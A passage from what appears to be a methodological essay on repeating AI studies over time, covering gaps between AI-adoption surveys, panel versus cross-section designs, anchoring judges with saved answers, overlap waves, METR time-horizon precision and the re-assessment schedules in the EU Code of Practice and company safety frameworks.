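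Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers employed at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. For example, if nine firms have 10 workers each, a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI but 55 percent of workers are employed at a firm that does.

Allen thinks such differences in who is sampled and what is counted are the main reason for the gap. A later paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), suggests that they explain less than he thought. Weighting the Census Bureau's data by employment raised the share from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the bureau's figure and the executives'. Most of the rest probably comes from the wording and from who answers. Allen notes that the bureau's question may make people think of substantial use, and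 that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

These gaps are much larger than a year's change in any one of the surveys. In the survey of workers, the share using generative AI for work rose by 9.7 points in the year to November 2025, less than half the 23-point gap between that survey and the Census Bureau's. Anyone tracking change therefore has to stay with one survey, even if another would give a better estimate of the level.

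### Fresh samples and returning ones

The Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes is a long-running repeated cross-section, mainly about working from home. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues have run it online every month since May 2020 and have collected more than 200,000 responses (*SWAA August 2026 Updates*, 2026).

Barrero and colleagues weight each month's answers to match the mix of age, sex, education and earnings among US workers between 2010 and 2019, so that a month with unusually many graduates doesn't look like a change in opinion. The results therefore describe a workforce with the make-up of the 2010s, but that make-up has since changed. They acknowledge that their sample may still include too many people who are comfortable with technology, which would matter more in a survey about AI than in one about working from home.

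They also had to change their main question, and they handled the break in the series better than the Census Bureau did. At first they asked people about their current work status. Since November 2021 they have asked where people worked on each day of the previous week. For the year before that, they used a statistical model to estimate answers to the new question from answers to another question in the survey. The estimates are less reliable than real answers, but they let the series continue.

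Samples of this size can detect fairly small changes. Barrero and colleagues asked the same question about working from home and health in January 2024 and July 2026, and received about 4,000 answers each time. Ignoring survey weights, a change of 2 to 3 percentage points between two such waves is unlikely to be due to chance. WORKBank's 1,500 workers would be enough to detect a change of about 5 percentage points, but only on a question that all of them answered.

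A repeated cross-section can't show how many people changed in each direction. If the share of firms using AI rises from 20 to 24 percent, 4 percent of firms may have started and none stopped, or 10 percent may have started and 6 percent stopped. Only a panel can distinguish the two cases, and the second would be a warning sign for companies that sell AI.

The Census Bureau's survey combines repeated cross-sections with a panel. The bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks. Each business is due to answer every twelve weeks, four or five times in all, before the bureau draws a new sample. Consecutive rounds show the overall trend using different businesses, and repeated answers from the same businesses could show how many stop using AI. Keeping each business for only about a year limits the drop-out that weakens longer panels.

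In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo seemed to show that large companies were using AI less. Willison recalls that the share fell from a peak of about 14 percent to 12. Only 2.2 percent of the survey's responses, about 440 per round, come from firms with 250 or more employees, so a single round could be wrong by 3 points either way. Averaging six rounds, as Willison does in his new chart, reduces the noise. On the survey's broader question, the share of large companies using AI rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. The 2025 decline was probably noise or a brief pause.

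### How use and attitudes have moved

There is strong evidence that more people are using AI at work. In the survey of workers that Allen cites, the share using generative AI for work rose from 31.0 to 40.7 percent in the year to November 2025, and the share using it daily rose from 9.1 to 12 percent.

Combining polls from different organisations can exaggerate this growth. Allen also cites a Gallup survey from mid-2025 in which 8 percent of workers used AI daily. Comparing that with the 12 percent from November suggests that daily use rose by half within months. But if use had grown steadily, the November survey would have found between 10 and 11 percent in mid-2025, so more than half of the difference comes from differences between the surveys. Awan and colleagues cite a Pew survey from January 2025 in which about half of US adults had used a language model, and a Rethink Priorities survey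 from early 2025 in which 91 percent of US technology workers had. A researcher who compared the Pew survey with a later survey of technology workers would find large growth even if nobody new had started using AI.

The evidence on attitudes is much weaker. WORKBank's figures suggest that about 6 percent of participants (23.0 percent of 28.0 percent) mentioned a fear of being replaced, but there is no second wave for comparison. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in *Firm Data on AI* that employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years, while executives expect it to cut employment by 0.7 percent. This compares two groups at one time, so it doesn't show whether either has become more optimistic.

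The best signs of change come from narrower groups, and they are mixed. Many of the developers METR approached no longer wanted to work without AI, and people who had personal conversations with ChatGPT for a month became more willing to confide in an AI, but visitors to Chatbot Arena became harder to please. These results are consistent with people relying more on AI and expecting more from it. None of them shows whether a typical office worker wants more tasks automated than in early 2025.

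### Forecasts also need a date

Some surveys ask for predictions that can be checked later. Since 2023, the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent did, and by the end of June actual use was in line with that, according to Allen. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 22 percent expected to, as Bonney and colleagues report. Use stayed between 17 and 20 percent until May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and reached 22 percent in July. Firms' predictions were therefore about right, perhaps slightly early.

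Such forecasts are easier than most because firms are predicting their own plans over a short period. Yotzov and colleagues instead asked executives to look three years ahead. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over that period, although nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. These forecasts reflect what executives knew about AI when they answered. A survey a year later could produce quite different forecasts, which would not mean the earlier ones were mistaken. Surveying the same executives again would show how their forecasts change and, eventually, which were right.

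Forecasts of AI's capabilities can fail much faster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters, gathered forecasts in 2026 that results nearly matched within weeks. Those forecasts were too recent to be badly out of date, so the forecasters probably underestimated the pace of progress. Once results pass a forecast, the institute learns little by asking the same question again, just as testers learn little from a saturated benchmark. It has to ask about a harder target, and the answers to the two questions won't form one series.

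The survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, another research group, has the opposite problem. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier rose by about 24 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, more than twice the median gap in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of published papers. The forecasts may still turn out to be accurate, and they are a useful record of what researchers expected at the end of 2024. But they may not reflect what researchers expected by September 2026, after many new models had been released.

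## How to plan a study that will be repeated

Researchers can reanalyze a study years later, but they can't recover answers they didn't save or settings they didn't record. Metaxa and Engler point out that if nobody asked a chatbot a question last year, nobody can find out now what it would have said then. Researchers therefore have to do much of the work of a repeated study in the first wave, before they know whether there will be a second.

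### Two models and two waves

Suppose a research group asks office workers to judge 400 answers from an AI model in the spring of 2025, and they find 60 percent acceptable. In the autumn of 2026 the group repeats the study with a new model, mixing in the old model's saved answers without telling the workers which are which. The workers accept 60 percent of the new answers but only 45 percent of the old ones. This suggests that the new model is better and that the workers have become stricter. If the group had not included the old answers, it would have seen 60 percent both times and might have concluded that AI had made no progress.

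| | First wave, spring 2025 | Second wave, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 45% |
| New model | Didn't exist yet | 60% |

The old answers haven't changed, so the 15-point fall comes from the judges. By the standard of autumn 2026, the new model is 15 points better than the old one, but the stricter judges cancelled out that improvement. With 400 answers in each cell, the margin of error on each 15-point difference is about 7 points. With 100, it would be about 14, barely small enough to distinguish a 15-point difference from zero.

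Without the re-judged answers, the group would have only the two figures of 60 percent, which could mean that nothing had changed, that a better model had been judged more strictly, or that a worse model had been judged more leniently. Without the new model, the group would know that the judges had become stricter but not whether models had improved. A group that began in autumn 2026 with both models would know which was better by that autumn's standard, but not whether the standard had changed.

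The group can't measure the fourth cell, so it has to estimate it by assuming that the judges became stricter towards both models by the same factor. The odds that a judge accepts an old answer fell from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 0.82 (45 to 55), a factor of 0.55. Dividing the new model's odds of 1.5 by 0.55 gives about 2.7, so under this assumption the judges of 2025 would have accepted about 73 percent of its answers. The reference-pair correction on Chatbot Arena relies on a similar assumption. The assumption would fail if, for example, the judges had become stricter only about invented references and the new model never invented any. The judges of 2025 would then have accepted 60 percent of its answers, the same share as the later judges.

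If the group recruits new judges for the second wave, it can't tell whether people became stricter or it happened to find stricter people. Having some of the first judges return for part of the work would help.

The same idea works for surveys of what people want from AI. Researchers could show respondents in both waves the same piece of AI work, such as a report that a 2025 model wrote, and ask whether they would use it, then ask the usual question about handing over the task to AI. If the answers about the old report stay the same while the desire to hand over the task rises, respondents are probably thinking of better AI in the second wave. WORKBank's survey had no such fixed example.

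### What to keep, renew and record

| Part of the study | In each wave | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A set of shared, unpublished tasks | Keep | The scores of two waves are on different scales |
| Saved answers | Keep, and have people judge them again | Stricter judges look like weaker models |
| A stored model with published weights | Keep, and run it again | A new harness looks like a new level of ability |
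| Question wording, answer scale and cutoff | Keep | A new wording looks like a new opinion |
| The leading model | Renew | The results describe a model that few people still use |
| The other tasks | Renew some | The tasks leak or become too easy |
| The people | Renew at least some | Drop-out looks like a change of opinion |
| Model version, harness, date and price | Record | Nobody can tell what the result was about |
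| Participants' earlier use of AI | Record | A more experienced sample looks like a change of opinion |

Saved answers show whether the judges have changed, but researchers need to rerun a stored model to see whether the new harness helps or hinders it. They should hold the model's weights themselves, since a company can withdraw or alter a model that it runs on its own computers.

The researchers should also run the stored model in their own software, without a company's filters. Metaxa and Engler note that hardware matters too, because models that run on phones are usually smaller and weaker than those in data centres.

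Reporting checklists already cover most of what to record about the model. Iacono suggests adding the region from which researchers accessed the model, the number of repetitions, and any observable refusals or switches to another model. The price belongs on the list because people judge a tool partly by its cost, and prices can change within days.

Researchers can easily forget to ask judges about their earlier use of AI, and a change in that use between waves can produce a false trend. Suppose that people who use AI daily accept 50 percent of answers and everyone else accepts 65 percent. If a fifth of the judges in the first wave are daily users, the overall rate is 62 percent. If the share rises to two-fifths in the second wave, the rate falls to 59 percent, although neither group has changed its standards. Researchers who asked about daily use can compare each group with the same group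 in the other wave.

A single question about how often people use AI may not be enough. Ru (2026) argues in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* that two people who each turn to AI ten times may use it very differently, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but the point is plausible and adding questions would take little time. Researchers could ask which parts of a task people usually give to AI and who decides whether the result is good enough.

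### The overlap wave

Researchers will eventually have to change the tasks, the software or the questions. When they do, they can run an overlap wave, in which they use the old and new versions together once, on the same models or on comparable groups of people. The difference between the two results is the effect of the change, and the researchers can then stop using the old version.

When METR replaced its test software, it measured the time horizons of five models on the old tasks in both the old and the new software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

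| Model | Old software (minutes) | New software (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

An overlap wave needs several models, because new software may suit some better than others. If METR had run only GPT-4o in both its old and new software, it might have concluded that the new software lowers horizons by a third, and if it had run only Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the new software raises them by a third. Some of these differences are noise, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better across the tasks in the old software. METR also ran three of the models on the new tasks in both the old and new software and found almost no difference.

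Researchers may not be able to choose when to run an overlap wave, because developers retire old models. METR used its old software to run two older OpenAI models on the new tasks before OpenAI retired them. The other scores on the new suite come from different software, but if METR had waited, it could not have tested these two models.

A survey can split its sample at random between the old and the new wording, as the Census Bureau could have done. If each half contains 1,000 firms, and 10 percent say yes to the old question and 17 percent to the new one, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 3 points. That is precise enough for the national series, but an industry with 100 firms in each half would have a margin of more than 9 points, so industry figures would need more firms in each half or several rounds with both wordings.

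Each overlap adds some error to the series. If the margin on each link is 3 points, four successive changes of instrument leave a margin of about 6 points between the first wave and the last (3 × √4). It is therefore better to introduce small improvements together than to change something in every wave. With data from the overlap, researchers can use linking formulas from educational testing to put both instruments on one scale.

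### How long to wait between waves

If two waves of a study are too close together, the change between them will be smaller than the measurement error, so the study can't detect it. The shortest useful interval is the smallest change the study can detect divided by the expected rate of change.

For example, METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent time horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Since horizons grow by doubling, the error is easiest to measure in doublings. The upper limit is 4.3 times the lower one, or 2.1 doublings. A 95 percent interval spans 2 × 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.54 doublings.

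Suppose METR measures a newer model with the same precision, and the errors in the two readings are independent. The difference between the readings has a standard error of √2 × 0.54, or 0.76 doublings. The difference has to exceed 1.96 times that, about 1.5 doublings, before we can be confident that it isn't noise. If the horizon doubles every four months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023, a change that large takes about six months.

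Six months is optimistic, though, because if the true gap is exactly 1.5 doublings, chance will push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting the change requires a gap of about 2.1 doublings, which takes eight and a half months. The wait also depends on the doubling time. At METR's fastest estimate of 89 days, 1.5 doublings take a little over four months, and at its long-run estimate of 197 days they take almost ten.

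Using the same tasks in each round of a study makes it possible to detect change sooner. METR explains that its intervals describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, so they include error from the choice of tasks. If the suite happens to contain some unusually easy long tasks, for example, every model's estimated time horizon will be too long. When two models take the same tasks, much of this error cancels out of the comparison.

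| Comparison (arithmetic) | Smallest detectable gap (doublings) | Months, if the horizon doubles every four |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, independent errors | 2.5 | 10 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, independent errors | 1.5 | 6 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, half of the error variance shared | 1.05 | 4 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, three-quarters of the error variance shared | 0.74 | 3 |

METR's larger suite cut the wait between useful readings from ten months to six. The last two rows depend on how much of the error two models share, which METR doesn't report. The five models that ran twice on the old tasks give some idea, as their two readings differed by 0.1 to 0.6 doublings, with a median of 0.3, even though the software changed between runs. Two different models would probably share less of the error than two runs of the same model, so three months seems close to the shortest interval worth planning for.

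More frequent readings are useful for estimating a trend. A line fitted to eight quarterly readings can show growth that is too small to detect between any two neighbouring readings. But researchers shouldn't treat each quarterly rise or fall as a real change.

The same calculation works for surveys. A survey of 1,500 workers can detect a change of about 5 percentage points. The share of US workers who use generative AI for work rose by 9.7 points in a year, so two waves six months apart should be enough to detect growth in use. If the share of workers who want a task automated moves by only 2 points a year, the same survey needs two and a half years between waves. Quarterly surveys would mostly measure noise and burden respondents.

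### Schedules and triggers

Researchers can set the dates of the waves in advance or run each wave in response to an event. The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that nobody chooses a date based on the results they expect. A team that tests a chatbot only after a burst of complaints will often start at an unlucky low point, and the next test will probably look better even if nothing has changed.

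Measuring on a schedule can also catch changes that nobody announced. Metaxa and Engler's weekly questions picked up the brief rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. The two also cite a four-month monitoring project that found sudden changes in answers about the 2024 US presidential election a few months before the vote. Studies run only after a trigger would have missed both changes, because outsiders had no sign of them until they measured.

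AI companies don't release models on a study's schedule, so a survey of the "best model" every January may come out a week before a much better model. Iacono suggests starting an update when a major successor in the same model family appears, when the company retires the tested model or materially changes its tools or how it assigns questions to models, or on a date set in advance. He plans to review his own paper by 17 July 2027, or earlier if important new evidence appears.

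Repeating a study when the best model has improved by a set amount works better than repeating it whenever a new model is released, because new models arrive every few days. For example, a group could run a new wave once the best model has gained 7 points on the ECI since the previous wave. At 14 points a year, that happens about every six months, but it would happen after three months if the rate of progress doubled. The group should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

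Fixed schedules and triggers also suit different parts of a study. Software can ask a model the same questions every week without taking up anyone's time, so those measurements should run on a fixed schedule. Judges and survey respondents cost more and get tired, so measurements that rely on them can wait for a trigger, with a maximum interval in case the trigger never comes. The group should write down the trigger before the first wave, or it will be tempted to start a new wave when the news looks favourable.

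### What AI companies have to repeat, and how often

AI companies face a similar planning problem when they assess whether their own models are dangerous. The most detailed published rules for this are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose what the act calls systemic risk.

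The chapter requires companies to update their risk assessments both on a schedule and after certain events. A company must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. If the model is among its most capable ones on the market, the company must then send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable one will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's own test. A company must update the report sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or when the model gets new tools.

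Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they define themselves, such as after a set amount of time or computing power. They must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

An old test can come to understate what an unchanged model can do, because testers get better at drawing out its abilities. This weakens the case for exempting unchanged models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for such underestimates by treating a single round of capability testing as a lower limit on what a model may do in real use. The EU code also requires an update when evaluation methods have improved materially.

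OpenAI's framework requires evaluations before release and allows further risk assessment throughout a model's life. OpenAI also uses this document as its public framework summary under the EU code, so the code's six-month rule should apply to its leading models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework was due for changes. Most of the Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and by August OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it sets.

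Anthropic's rules have changed even faster. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. The February 2026 version committed Anthropic to a public Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. A researcher who compares safety practice across companies or years therefore has to record the policy version as well as the model version.

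Anthropic's policy also contains a trigger based on a jump in capability. The company can cross its threshold for automated research if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

Such a trigger would be slow to go off if it relied on measurements like METR's. If the horizon normally doubles every four months and the pace then doubles, the horizon will have grown by three doublings after six months instead of 1.5. That gap of 1.5 doublings is just large enough to detect with two independent readings, so the company might not recognise the faster pace for half a year. The interval around METR's estimate of the recent speed-up extends well below a doubling, so the estimate wouldn't establish whether progress had doubled even if METR used the same baseline as the policy.

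The companies' fixed intervals of three to six months are about as short as the calculation for METR's measure would justify. But the companies want to know whether a model is still safe enough to offer, and a serious incident or a new set of tools can change that overnight. A researcher tracking ability over time can usually wait longer.

### What repetition costs

In the example at the start of this section, re-judging the 400 old answers doubles the grading in the second wave. At 11.4 minutes per grading, the average in the Remote Labor Index, the extra work takes 76 hours, which is a small amount of time for what it reveals. A trial can be far more expensive. The one with novices in a biology laboratory cost $1.9 million.

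Trial researchers can save some money by making the group without AI smaller in later waves and checking its results against the first wave's. They shouldn't drop that group altogether, because people recruited in 2027 may be more or less able than those recruited in 2025.

Iacono recommends testing newer models on a small set of cases, which is much cheaper than a full rerun. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether results on such a small set predict the results of a full rerun.

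The choice of tasks can also bias the result. If researchers rerun only the tasks that the old model failed, the score can't fall, and even the old model would pass some of them by luck on a second attempt. Researchers should include some tasks that the old model passed and, if possible, rerun the old model on the same set.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute drop-out in long studies partly to having to take part at set times. If 80 percent of a panel returns for each new wave, 41 percent of the original members are left in the fifth. Analysing records of ordinary use avoids scheduled sessions, but companies hold most of those records, and researchers can't use them to establish what caused a change without random assignment. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend asking participants for consent repeatedly, because someone who agreed to share conversations in the first month may feel differently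 after telling a chatbot something personal.

The anchors also become less useful over time. Shared tasks can leak, and judges may learn to recognise old answers by their style, which would make the re-judging less blind. A stored model eventually becomes so weak that almost any good model beats it, and the comparison then hardly separates one new model from another. On Chatbot Arena, a model from August 2024 has an expected score of 78 percent against one from May 2023. At the same pace, the best model would score about 93 percent against the old one after another 15 months and about 98 percent after 15 more. Researchers should add a newer stored model every year or two and run it alongside the old one at least once before dropping the old one.

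Given these costs, it often makes sense to study questions whose answers change slowly. A group that can run only one wave will learn more of lasting value by studying how people check AI's work, or what novices achieve without AI, than by scoring this month's best model. For findings about people, Iacono suggests asking whether the explanation depends on how capable the model is or on how the company designed the product. A finding that workers miss errors because the answers sound confident may hold for several generations of models, but if they miss errors because the product hides its sources, a redesign could make the finding outdated within a week.

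But some decisions depend on the numbers that change fastest. A government that wants to know whether AI can help a novice make a dangerous virus can't use a finding about trust instead, and a firm choosing a coding assistant needs this year's scores. For these questions, it makes sense to spend less on the first wave and save money for the second. A group with a budget for 1,200 judgments could spend 400 on the first wave and 800 on the second, the split that the two-by-two design requires.
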